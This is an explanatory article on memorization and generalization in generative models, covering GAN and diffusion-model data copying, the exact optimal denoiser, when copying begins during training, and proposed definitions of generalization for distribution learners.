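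StyleGAN-ADA, the version of StyleGAN2 that Karras and colleagues trained with distorted images, apparently produced the most copies among the public GANs. The paper shows every recovered image for the other GANs, but only the 120 closest matches for StyleGAN-ADA and for the diffusion model. That result would fit the finding that BigGAN copied more when trained with distorted images, although StyleGAN-ADA differs from the other GANs in many ways. The 120 images are 0.24% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so this is data-copying on a small scale, far from the memorization limit.

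These measurements date from 2017 to 2023, so they don't cover R3GAN, the paired-loss model that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, or the newer generators trained with a discriminator to produce images in a few steps. If older GANs avoided copying partly because their training broke down, more stable training could make copying more common, and the older results may not apply to these newer models.

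## Do diffusion models and other generative models have the same limit?

For most kinds of generative model, as for GANs, a perfect score on the training samples means memorizing them. The network that minimizes a diffusion model's training loss is given by an exact formula and can only reproduce training samples. Diffusion models copy small datasets if they train for long enough. On large datasets this takes so long that training normally stops first.

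### The general argument

*A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* argues that any useful model of this kind should end up memorizing its training samples. The target P* could be any distribution, so a useful model must be able to converge to whatever distribution it trains on, which in practice is the empirical distribution P*(n).

The first half of this argument concerns capacity, and the paper has proofs for three types of model. The first type, such as the bias potential model, represents a density. The second, which includes GANs, learns a generator without a preset pairing of latent vectors and samples. In the third, which includes diffusion models, the training procedure fixes the route from noise to data in advance. For each type, even simple random-feature networks can approximate any distribution on a bounded region as closely as we like, as measured by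 W2. This holds even for invertible generators if their weights can grow without limit.

The second half, that training reaches the target distribution, is proved only for the bias potential model and the simplified GAN. The paper states it as a belief for other models, because any desirable model should have this property. But the property is stronger than necessary, since a model that could learn every smooth distribution but no finite list of points would be just as useful for photographs.

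For some models, the training loss alone determines the optimum. An autoregressive language model, which predicts each token of a text from the ones before it, minimizes the average of −log P(x) over its training texts. If the n texts are all different, this average reaches its minimum, log n, only when the model gives each text probability 1/n.

### The exact solution for a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The program adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to a training image, and the network estimates the original from the noisy version. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images and over noise levels from barely visible to overwhelming. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little towards the network's current estimate while lowering σ. Each step follows the direction of the score, the gradient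 of the logarithm of the density of noisy images.

Suppose that the training set is x1, …, xn and that the network h can compute any function. A noisy image is y = xi + σξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. (Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which only changes the scaling.) Since h can take any value at each y, the squared error is smallest when h(y) is the average of the training images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is:

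h(y) = w1(y)·x1 + … + wn(y)·xn

By Bayes' rule, the weights are

wi(y) = exp(−‖y − xi‖²/(2σ²)) / Σj exp(−‖y − xj‖²/(2σ²))

This is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The score is (h(y) − y)/σ², a weighted average of the directions from y to the training images, divided by σ². *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as each training image pulling the noisy image towards itself.

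For example, let the training samples be −1 and 1, and let the noisy value be 0.1.

| Noise σ | Weight on −1 | Weight on 1 | Best estimate of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

At high noise, the best estimate is close to the average of the whole training set. At low noise, the nearest training sample gets almost all the weight, even if it is only slightly nearer than the others.

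In the version of the sampler that adds no new randomness, y moves according to

dy/dσ = (y − h(y))/σ

Once one training sample xi has nearly all the weight, h(y) stays at xi, and the distance from y to xi shrinks in proportion to σ, so at σ = 0 the output is xi. Because the sampler exactly reverses the process that added noise to the training set, random starting noise leads to each training sample with probability 1/n, which is the memorization limit. Real samplers stop at a small positive noise level, so their output would be a very slightly blurred training sample. Bonnaire and colleagues note that avoiding this outcome would take a number of training samples exponential in the dimension.

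A GAN has no such formula, because its generator's loss depends on a discriminator that changes throughout training. A diffusion model's loss is convex in the function h and has a single minimizer, which doesn't depend on any other network. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore treats memorization as the default and examines why well-trained models often avoid it.

For a very wide network in which only the output weights are trained, the loss is also convex in the weights, so gradient descent brings it as close to the minimum as we like. *A Mathematical Framework* shows that, with a suitable weighting of noise levels, the KL divergence from the slightly blurred training set to the model's output is at most the excess loss plus a small error from the starting noise. This idealized diffusion model therefore memorizes the training set. The loss isn't convex in the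 weights of a deep network, so the argument doesn't cover the models people use.

### The true distribution scores worse

A diffusion model that had learned P* perfectly would have a higher training loss than one that had memorized the training samples. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gap at each noise level equals the squared difference between the true score and the score of the training samples, averaged over noisy training images. When the data form well-separated clusters and n is not exponentially large in the dimension d, this gap is at least of order d/σ² at low noise.

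The gap arises because the memorizing network has stored the training images, so near one of them it can remove the added noise exactly. A network that has learned only P* can't distinguish a small displacement caused by noise from a slightly different image. The theorem assumes that the data spread out in all d dimensions. If photographs lie near a lower-dimensional surface, both networks can identify noise that points away from the surface, and the gap should depend on the surface's dimension instead of d.

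With a lot of noise added, the training samples and the true distribution look much more alike. Shah and colleagues argue that memorization is needed only at low noise, where a model fills in fine detail. Before training, they make one noisy copy of each training image, and they use only these copies to train the model at high noise levels. This substantially reduced memorization without making the images worse, including in models trained on as few as 300 faces.

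*Provable Separations* also finds that a network must grow with n to reproduce the memorizing score, while the true score of a smooth distribution has a compact representation. Some networks are therefore large enough to learn P* but too small to memorize the samples. The paper reports that pruning diffusion transformers (removing part of the network) reduced memorization while maintaining image quality.

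Network size can't be the whole explanation, though. The image model in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) had about half a billion parameters, roughly ten for every pixel value in its largest training set, yet it still produced new images for much of its training.

### New images first, copies later

Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with about four million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with FID. They treated an image as memorized if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

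FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training photograph. With 1,024 photographs, that is about 307,000 steps, so the model makes good new images for some 200,000 steps before it starts copying. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before FID reached its minimum. With 32,768 photographs, copying should begin after nearly ten million steps, and the losses on training and held-out photographs were still close after eleven million.

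Widening the network shortened both times by the same factor, so the smallest training set that leaves a window hardly changed between one million and sixteen million parameters. Bonnaire and colleagues also expect a second, much larger threshold for training set size, above which a network of a given size can't memorize however long it trains.

Favero and colleagues saw the same order of events in larger models, which they trained on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. Losses on training and held-out images fell together at first, then separated at a time roughly proportional to the number of training images, and copying began. By the end, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. A rate of 100% is about as close to the memorization limit as these measurements can come, though it doesn't show that every training image appears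 equally often. With 16,384 images, stopping when the losses separated gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies.

They found the same proportionality when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They also found it when they trained a text diffusion model, which fills in masked characters, on 64 to 1,024 passages. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) extends the result to autoregressive models. The time to memorization grew as n to the power 1.0 to 1.1 for both diffusion transformers and GPT-style models.

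A long delay before copying is useful only if the model learns P* during that time. Favero and colleagues tested this with strings from an artificial grammar that took about 4,096 examples to learn. A model trained on 256 examples produced valid strings only by copying, while one trained on 16,384 produced new valid strings well before it began to copy. In a deeper grammar that took about 10,000 examples to learn, a model trained on 1,024 learned the local rules but never the global ones, and its output became fully consistent only once it was copying.

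### Why more data delays copying

As in the simplified GAN, the explanation involves components learned at different speeds. Favero and colleagues analyse kernel regression, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move. To memorize, the model has to learn a sharp local correction around each training sample. Each sample accounts for only 1/n of the loss, so the eigenvalue for its correction is proportional to σ^ν/n, where ν depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Learning the correction therefore takes time of at least order n/σ^ν. The eigenvalues for the broad features of P* don't shrink as n grows, so the time to learn those features stays the same.

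Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the slow components to the way training reuses each image with different noise. With only one noise pattern per image, training would be an ordinary regression problem with no separate slow group. Reusing the images creates a second group of eigenvalues, smaller than the first by a factor of about n/d when n is much larger than d. Memorization should then take about n/d times as long as learning the broad features. In the experiments with celebrity photographs, where d is 1,024, the measured ratio was about n/330, roughly three times the prediction, which is close for a theory that ignores constants.

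Urfin and colleagues then tested whether these components cause the copying. They added a penalty aimed at the slow group while training ordinary image networks, and it suppressed memorization. This is stronger evidence than the matching time scales because they changed the proposed cause and observed the effect.

Earlier bounds gave a much narrower window. *A Mathematical Framework* estimates heuristically that after training time t, the KL divergence of a diffusion model from P* is at most of order 1/t + t²/√n. The second term stays small only up to a time of order n^(1/4), so going from 2,048 to 16,384 images would extend the guaranteed window by a factor of 1.7. Favero and colleagues measured a delay that grew about eightfold. The two results are compatible because the estimate is only an upper bound on the error.

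### Complications found in 2026

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider it largely settled that the training time needed to memorize grows with the dataset until it becomes impractical, which is why large diffusion models don't memorize. Their own runs on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images confirm that this time is proportional to dataset size. Applying the result to datasets of millions of images is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. The explanation also covers only wholesale memorization. Shah and colleagues point out that text-to-image models can reproduce individual training images even after training on billions of them.

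Marion and Wu also found that the number of steps before memorization is inversely proportional to the batch size, the number of images per step. Memorization would then begin after a fixed number of passes through the data. Bonnaire and colleagues had rejected this explanation because the delay still grew with n when every step used the whole dataset, even though all the models had then seen each of their images equally often at any given step. Favero and colleagues likewise found almost the same memorization time for small batches and for the whole dataset. The conflict is unresolved, so it is unclear whether a stopping time chosen in advance should be set in steps or in passes.

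Quality doesn't always improve steadily before copying begins, either. In Marion and Wu's runs on CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, even though the training loss was already low during the rise. They have no explanation, and they did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet.

The usual signal for stopping training, a rise in held-out loss, may also come too late. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained the same network on two separate datasets and compared the results. Generated images were already unusually close to the training set while the held-out loss was still falling. This is consistent with Favero and colleagues finding no copies in their early-stopped model, because their test counts only near-exact copies. In the terms used for GANs, data-copying can begin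 well before a model resembles the memorization limit.

Samples also don't all reach that point at the same time. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that more probable training examples appear in the output earlier, and that models memorize parts of examples before whole ones. Some of the early appearances may not be due to memorization, since a model that had learned P* perfectly would also produce probable examples more often. Still, the result supports Bai, Hsieh and colleagues' objection about GANs that no single stopping time suits the whole dataset.

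Diffusion models can also generate the same image repeatedly even when it is not in the training set. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on increasingly large sets of images and found these "spurious" outputs at the boundary between copying training images and generating new ones. Arora and Zhang found similar duplicates among faces generated by GANs. For photographs of churches, Pham's spurious outputs were most common with about 4,900 training images. Wider networks needed larger training sets before they stopped copying.

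### What carries over to GANs

The window also widens with n for the simplified GAN, at least in theory, because its smooth discriminator plays the same role as the smooth network in a diffusion model. The early-stopping bound for that GAN guarantees only a delay of order √n, which is shorter than the delay proportional to n measured in diffusion models, but the actual delay could be longer.

The evidence from real GANs is indirect. A widening window would explain why Feng and colleagues found less copying on larger datasets, but so would a generator too small to store more images. In the runs of Karras and colleagues, more data delayed a breakdown rather than a clean transition to copying. Neither group measured how the time at which copying starts depends on n.

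Diffusion models have a fixed training target, which GANs lack. For a given noisy image, the estimate that minimizes a diffusion model's loss stays the same throughout training, so further training can keep moving the network towards it. A GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that changes in response to it, and in the one-sample example of Mescheder and colleagues, the two circle the memorizing solution forever. A fixed target also makes the loss on held-out images comparable across training steps, which let Favero and colleagues see when overfitting began. A GAN's loss isn't comparable in this way because it depends on how good the discriminator is at each step.

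Researchers could observe diffusion models memorizing because training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands or millions of steps. If a GAN has not memorized its training set after a long run, the period before memorization begins may be long, or training may have broken down first.

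## Why does the supervised definition of generalization not carry over?

In supervised learning, a model generalizes if it performs well on data it has not seen, and a model that fits its training data perfectly can still do so. But a model that learns a distribution can fit its samples perfectly only by reproducing them, so it generates nothing new. GANs also give no probability for a new image, so we can learn much less about them from held-out data.

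### The supervised definition

A supervised model learns a function f from inputs x to labels y, for example from photographs to the labels "cat" and "dog". A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error of one prediction. The population risk is the average loss over the true distribution of labelled examples, and the empirical risk is the average over the n training examples:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

R_n(f) = (1/n) (ℓ(f(x1), y1) + … + ℓ(f(xn), yn))

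The generalization gap is R(f) − R_n(f). Classical theory limits the model's capacity so that the gap is small for every function it could learn. A low training error then guarantees a low error on new data. Belkin (2021) calls such guarantees "what you see is what you get" in *Fit without fear*.

A model can still predict well when the gap is large. Belkin describes experiments with kernel machines, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The experimenters randomized some of the labels and fitted every training label exactly. If 80% of the labels in a two-class problem are random, even the best possible classifier gets at least 40% of new labels wrong. A machine with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 0.4, which is large given that random guessing has an error of 0.5. Yet one type of kernel machine came very close to the best possible error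 even at this noise level. The quality of a model's predictions therefore depends on how its population risk compares with the lowest achievable risk.

### Why a perfect fit can predict well

The training labels determine f only at n inputs, so infinitely many functions fit them, and the training method selects one. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the function that fits the labels with the smallest weights, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes. Kernel machines likewise select the smoothest function that fits the labels, as measured by the kernel's norm. Researchers call it benign overfitting when the selected function fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

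Belkin gives a geometric example in which the training inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). The correct label is 1 everywhere, but one corner is mislabeled −1. A classifier that interpolates linearly between the corners makes mistakes only near that corner, in a fraction 2^(-d) of the volume. That is half of the simplex in one dimension but less than 0.1% in ten.

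Overfitting isn't always benign. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that benign overfitting requires far more directions in parameter space that are unimportant for prediction than there are training examples. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) finds that it generally doesn't occur in linear regression when the true relationship isn't linear. The contrast with learning a distribution is therefore only that a perfect fit to labels can generalize.

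### Five points, with and without labels

Suppose a training set contains the inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each labelled with its square. Joining the five labelled points with straight lines, and extending the first and last lines to the inputs 0 and 1, gives a function with no training error. At the new input 0.4 it predicts 0.17, while the correct answer is 0.16, and its root mean square error over the interval from 0 to 1 is about 0.01.

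Now add the wave sin(5π(x − 0.1)), which is zero at all five inputs. The training error is still zero, but the prediction at 0.4 becomes −0.83 and the root mean square error rises to about 0.7. The data can't decide between the two functions, but a preference for smoothness can. (This works because the labels are exact. With noisy labels, the straight lines would add about two thirds of the noise variance to the squared error between the points, which is not benign.)

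Without the labels, the five numbers are samples, and we can take the target to be the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A distribution that fits them perfectly gives each one a probability of 1/5. These probabilities add up to 1, so every other number has probability 0. More generally, for any n samples and any distance that is zero only between equal distributions, P*(n) is the only perfect fit, so we cannot choose a smoother one. For this reason, *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* calls the solution to the problem conceptually trivial, in contrast to regression.

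A model with a density can't reach P*(n), but it can get closer and closer. The table gives scores for a model that averages five normal curves of width σ, one centered on each sample. The scores are average log densities, and higher is better.

| Model | Score on the five samples | Score on new draws |
|---|---|---|
| Curves with σ = 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Curves with σ = 0.01 | 2.08 | −14.6 |
| Curves with σ = 0.001 | 4.38 | −1,662 |
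| True distribution | 0 | 0 |

As the curves narrow, the training score rises without limit and the score on new draws collapses.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers memorize their data and still generalize, but they only have to label the new inputs they are given, while a generator has to produce new inputs itself. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training input. It has no training error, and Belkin notes that with enough data its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible.

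Storing the data does no harm in itself, as the objection says. The model with σ = 0.1 also stores all five samples, and it scores almost as well as the true distribution on new draws. It generalizes because it doesn't fit the samples closely. But this kind of smoothing works poorly in high dimensions. Yang and E cite an error rate of n^(-4/(d+4)) for n samples in d dimensions, so in 100 dimensions, halving the error takes about 67 million times as many samples.

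The uniqueness argument also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that the loss detects every difference. Suppose a discriminator compares only means and variances. The five samples have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.08, and so does the uniform distribution between about 0.01 and 0.99. That distribution therefore has zero training loss, and it is almost exactly the target. With a discriminator this weak, many distributions have zero training loss, as many functions can in regression, but P*(n) is still one of them.

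### No latent vector has a correct image

In regression, each training input comes with a label. A GAN's generator also computes a function, from latent vectors to images, but its training data contain only images. The data don't specify which image a given latent vector should produce, and many assignments are equally good. *A Mathematical Framework* gives an example in which the latent variable z and the target are both uniform between 0 and 1. For every positive whole number k, the generator that multiplies z by k and keeps only the fractional part produces the target distribution exactly.

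Yang and E make the relation to regression precise. If P is the distribution that a generator G produces, and the latent distribution has a density, then

W2(P, P*) = inf ‖G − G*‖

Here G* ranges over all generators that produce exactly P*, ‖·‖ is the root mean square difference over latent vectors, and inf is the smallest value that this difference reaches or approaches. So the W2 distance is an ordinary regression error between G and the closest perfect generator.

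Any G* pairs each output G(z) with a point G*(z) of the target. This is one way to move P onto P*, so the distance between G and G* can't be less than W2. If P has a density, the optimal way to move P onto P* sends each output x to a single point h(x). The generator h(G(z)) then produces P* and is exactly W2 away from G.

Suppose z and the target are both uniform between 0 and 1, and someone grades the generator 1 − z against the perfect generator z. Its root mean square error is 0.58, even though its output distribution matches the target exactly. The identity avoids this mistake by comparing 1 − z with itself.

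Replacing P* with the training samples gives the regression version of memorization. The perfect generators are then those that map 1/n of latent space to each sample. There are infinitely many, and even if z is split into five equal intervals for five samples, there are 120 ways to assign the intervals to the samples. So, as in regression, many functions fit perfectly, but in the GAN they all produce the same five numbers.

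If each sample came paired with a latent value, a perfect fit could be harmless again. For example, if the latent values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are paired with the same five numbers as outputs, the straight line G(z) = z fits every pair and produces the uniform target exactly. But if the outputs are in the order 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, joining the points gives a zigzag. This generator produces numbers between 0.3 and 0.5 about twice as often as numbers between 0.1 and 0.3, and none below 0.1 or above 0.9. The result depends on the pairing, and the samples don't determine which pairing is right.

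Diffusion models do have a regression target, but this doesn't make benign overfitting possible. The training program keeps drawing new noise, so the noisy inputs eventually cover the whole space and leave no gaps where the network's output is unconstrained.

### Held-out data without a likelihood

Researchers test a supervised model by averaging its loss over examples it didn't train on. With 10,000 test examples, the standard error of a measured error rate is at most half a percentage point, however many dimensions the inputs have.

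A distribution learner needs a score that researchers can average over held-out samples in the same way. *A Mathematical Framework* proves that if the score s(p(x)) depends only on the model's density p(x) at each sample, it has to be the log-likelihood. For the true density p* to get the best average score, moving a little probability from one place to another must not improve that average. This requires p*(x)·s′(p*(x)) to be the same at every x. For that to hold for every true density, p·s′(p) must be constant, so s(p) is a multiple of log p plus a constant.

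*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out that a GAN gives neither an exact likelihood nor an estimate of one for any image, so researchers can only draw outputs and compare them with held-out images.

W2 detects memorization in theory, but the curse of dimensionality makes it a poor choice for this comparison. In 100 dimensions, the distance between two independent sets of draws from the same distribution falls by only about 5% when each set grows from 10,000 draws to a million, so even a perfect model appears far from the target. *A Mathematical Framework* therefore considers W2 and KL test errors suitable only for theory.

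A more basic problem affects every distance. If a model has memorized 50,000 photographs, a batch of 50 outputs contains no repeats about 98% of the time. Such a batch consists of 50 independent draws from P*, because the training photographs were drawn from P*, so no comparison with held-out photographs can distinguish it from the output of a perfect model. Detecting the copying requires the training set or a batch large enough to contain repeats.

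### How far likelihood helps

When a model has a likelihood, memorization lowers its score on held-out data, as the narrow curves show. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) points out that a lookup table of training images generates convincing pictures but has a poor likelihood on test data. *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) still measures generalization by the likelihood of held-out data, but measures memorization separately, from the distances between outputs and their nearest training samples.

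Copying has to be measured separately because a good held-out likelihood doesn't rule it out. Theis and colleagues consider a model that samples from a good density p 1% of the time and copies a stored image the other 99%. Its density is at least 0.01·p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61, below that of p. This difference is hardly noticeable on the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands.

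The generalization gap is large for the simplest version of this model, which stores exact training images with very little noise. Its likelihood is far higher on the training images than on held-out ones. If the model instead stored shifted versions of the training images, both likelihoods would come almost entirely from p, and the gap would be about as small as p's.

van den Burg and Williams use likelihood in a more targeted way. Their memorization score measures how much the model's density at a particular training example depends on having that example in the training set. This can reveal memorization of single examples, which an average over held-out data may hide.

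Likelihood can also be misleadingly high. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a density with narrow enough spikes at whole numbers can give even test images an arbitrarily high likelihood. Researchers prevent this by adding uniform noise to the pixels.

For models without a likelihood, researchers often used the Parzen window estimate instead, which puts a Gaussian on each of many generated samples and scores test data under the resulting density. Theis and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with a model that only returns one of 10,000 averages of similar training digits. This model scored 313, while real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243. The estimate therefore ranked something close to a lookup table above the true distribution, even though the model's actual log-likelihood is minus infinity.

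### Bringing back the supervised bound

Fixing the class of discriminators gives GANs a guarantee of the classical kind. Let d be the neural net distance for that class. By the triangle inequality, every model P satisfies

|d(P, P*) − d(P, P*(n))| ≤ d(P*, P*(n))

The left side is the generalization gap. The right side doesn't depend on the model, and it shrinks as 1/√n. For the random-feature discriminators of norm at most 1 in Yang and E's theory, the right side is at most about 0.024 for a million 512 × 512 colour images, with 95% probability. The training loss is then close to the loss on the true distribution.

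A model that memorizes the training samples can have a low neural net distance to the target distribution, as the result of Arora and colleagues implies. In regression, a low population risk means accurate predictions on new inputs, whereas a low neural net distance means only that the discriminators used to measure it can't distinguish the model from the target.

A stronger distance causes a different problem. With W2, the memorizing model has a training loss of zero and a population loss of W2(P*, P*(n)). A perfect model has the same two values, swapped. For the five evenly spaced points, the gap is 0.058 for the memorizing model and −0.058 for the perfect one, so a definition that only requires a gap close to zero can't distinguish them. The population loss can, but nobody can compute it for photographs.

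### Which difficulties are specific to GANs

An autoregressive language model has the first difficulty but not the second. It would fit its training data perfectly only by producing nothing but the training texts, so it too must stop short of a perfect fit or be limited in what it can represent. But it gives a probability to every held-out text, so its developers can see when further training makes it worse. They can do this without the missing pairs, because computing the likelihood of an image or text doesn't require knowing which random numbers should have produced it.

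Researchers can also evaluate a diffusion model's loss on held-out data, but that loss measures how well the network removes noise. Maillard and Goldt warn that a small error on test images doesn't necessarily mean that the model generates good and varied new images.

Any model that learns a distribution faces the problem that only one distribution fits the training data perfectly. The lack of a usable held-out score affects only GANs and other models without a likelihood. Giving a GAN a likelihood would remove only this second problem, and even then, a model that copies training samples 99% of the time could score almost as well as one that never copies.

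## What definitions of generalization have been proposed for distribution learners?

A definition of generalization for generative models should reject two useless models. The memorizing model draws every output at random from the n training samples. The data-blind model ignores these samples, for example by producing the same grey image every time. The definition should accept a perfect model, whose outputs follow the target distribution P* exactly. Most proposed definitions get at least one of these three cases wrong.

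### A small gap between two distances

Arora and colleagues adapted the supervised definition by replacing the training and test errors with distances between distributions. Let d be any such distance, and let P̂ be the empirical distribution of a batch of outputs from the model P. The model generalizes with error ε if, with high probability,

|d(P*, P) − d(P*(n), P̂)| ≤ ε

The first distance is between the model and the target, and nobody can measure it. The second is between a batch of outputs and the training samples, and GAN training is meant to reduce it. The batch size can grow only polynomially because training has to finish in a reasonable time.

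With the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance W1, even a perfect model does not count as generalizing. Arora and colleagues take P* to be a Gaussian in many dimensions, scaled so that its draws have length about 1. Independent draws are then nearly perpendicular and about 1.4 apart. More samples hardly help, since in 1,000 dimensions a new draw is still about 1.3 from the nearest of a million samples. Arora and colleagues prove that the W1 distance between P* and its samples is at least 1.1, and that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum. A perfect model is therefore at distance 0 from P*, but a batch of its outputs is more than 1 from the training samples in W1. A large batch of outputs from the memorizing model matches the training samples almost exactly, but the model is more than 1 from P* in W1.

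With W1 distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a perfect model fails the definition, but a model that ignores its data and always outputs the same point satisfies it. The W1 distance between this model and P* is the average distance from that point to a draw from P*, which the training samples estimate well. The model's Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 from both P* and the samples.

The neural net distance for a fixed class of discriminators makes the gap small for every model. Arora and colleagues prove that the gap is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), if the training set and the batch each contain at least

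c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²

samples. Here p is the number of discriminator parameters, c is a universal constant, and L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters. The loss applies a function φ to that output, and Δ and L_φ limit the size and slope of φ. The original GAN uses φ(x) = log x, which has no lower limit, so the theorem covers a modified version, log(δ + (1 − δ)x), which never falls below log δ.

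The bound holds at every training step, even though the generator keeps learning from the same samples. It covers all discriminators in the class at once, so it doesn't depend on how the generator was trained. It requires only that the logarithm of the number of steps be at most p, which is true of any realistic run.

A guarantee that holds for every model can't separate good models from bad ones. The grey-image model passes because it is about equally far from P* and from the training samples. The memorizing model also passes, and it even looks successful because its neural net distance from P* is at most about ε. A small gap between the training distance and the true distance only means that the first is a reliable estimate of the second.

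### Comparison with the best available model

Zhang and colleagues (2018) instead compared the trained model with the best model that its generator could have produced. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, give this version of the generalization error as

d(P*, Pn) − inf d(P*, Q)

Pn is the model closest to the training samples, and Q ranges over all the models that the generator can produce.

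The triangle inequality bounds this error. The distance from P* to Pn is at most d(P*, P*(n)) + d(P*(n), Pn). No other model is closer to the samples than Pn, so the second term is at most d(P*(n), Q) for every model Q. By the triangle inequality again, d(P*(n), Q) is at most d(P*(n), P*) + d(P*, Q). The error is therefore at most 2d(P*, P*(n)), which falls as 1/√n for the neural net distance.

A data-blind model now fails, unless the generator could not have done better. The memorizing model still passes, because its distance from P* is exactly d(P*, P*(n)), and its error can't be larger than that distance.

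Ji and Liang also prove that no method can estimate the neural net distance from n real and m generated samples with a worst-case error that falls faster than the larger of 1/√n and 1/√m. Comparing the two sets of samples directly achieves this rate. Their bounds depend on the size of the discriminator's weights, whereas Arora and colleagues' bound depends on the number of parameters. A discriminator with millions of small weights may therefore need far fewer samples than its parameter count suggests, but it would also be worse at distinguishing a memorizing model from P*.

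### An error rate that does not depend on dimension

Yang and E turn the sensitivity of W2 to memorization into a criterion. The error should fall at a rate that doesn't get worse as the dimension grows:

E[W2(P*, Pn)] ≤ C·n^(−α)

for every target P* in a limited class, with the same α > 0 in every dimension. Yang and E's early-stopped GAN meets the criterion for targets that the discriminator's network can represent easily.

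The memorizing model fails because its error falls at a rate of only about n^(−1/d) for any target with a density. The data-blind model fails because its error doesn't fall at all. A perfect model has no error, so it passes.

The criterion even rules out occasional copying. Suppose that P* has a bounded density, and that a model copies a training sample 1% of the time and otherwise draws from P*. Matching the model's distribution to P* requires spreading the copied 1% of the probability from the n training points over the space around them. The model's squared W2 error is at most 1% of the memorizing model's, so its W2 error is at most a tenth as large, but that error still falls only as about n^(−1/d).

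However, the criterion describes a training method across many sample sizes and dimensions, so someone with one trained GAN and 70,000 photographs can't observe a rate. The constant C may also grow exponentially with dimension, as the early-stopping constants can.

### The best possible rate for a given discriminator

Another approach is to count a model as good if it does as well as any algorithm could. An algorithm's worst-case error is its largest expected distance from the target over a class of target distributions, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm can achieve. *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (Liang, 2018) and *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses* (Singh, Uppal and colleagues, 2018) calculate how fast the minimax error falls as the number of training samples, n, grows.

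Suppose that the discriminators are all functions with bounded derivatives up to order s, and that the target densities have bounded derivatives up to order t. The minimax error falls as

n^(−(s+t)/(2t+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower

With s = 1, the distance is essentially W1. Larger values of s allow only smoother discriminators, which detect less.

The rate comes from splitting the density into waves of different frequencies. The n samples determine the size of each wave to within about 1/√n. A discriminator with s bounded derivatives responds to a wave of frequency k with a strength of at most about k^(−s), and in d dimensions the number of waves near frequency k grows as k^(d−1). The squared distance between P* and its samples is therefore at most about

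(1/n) Σ k^(d−1)·k^(−2s)

where the sum is over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This sum is finite exactly when s is greater than d/2. In that case the training samples are within order 1/√n of P*, whatever P* is, and no algorithm has a better rate. The memorizing model is then as good as any model can be. Singh and colleagues show that the same is true of MMD if the kernel depends only on the difference between two points.

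When s is below d/2, most of the error comes from the high frequencies. Smoothing the samples by discarding all waves above a frequency of about n^(1/(2t+d)) then gives the best rate. The memorizing model keeps these waves, and its error falls only as n^(−s/d). The table shows how many times larger the training set must be to halve the error when d = 20 and t = 5.

| Discriminator smoothness s | Memorizing model | Best algorithm |
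|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million | 32 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 |
| 11 or more | 4 | 4 |

The memorizing model fails this test only because the targets are smooth. If nothing is known about their smoothness (t = 0), its rate is again the best possible, even in W1. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021) points out that a GAN fitted to the training samples can't exploit the target's smoothness, because the empirical distribution of those samples isn't smooth. Singh and colleagues state the faster rate for a GAN trained on the raw samples, but they build on a bound for a smoothed estimate, so their result probably needs smoothing too.

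Liang's remedy is to train on a smoothed version of the samples, for example by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Liang identifies this with "instance noise", an existing technique for stabilizing GANs. Sinn and Rawat's proof implies that the noise changes the optimum only if it isn't also added to the generated images.

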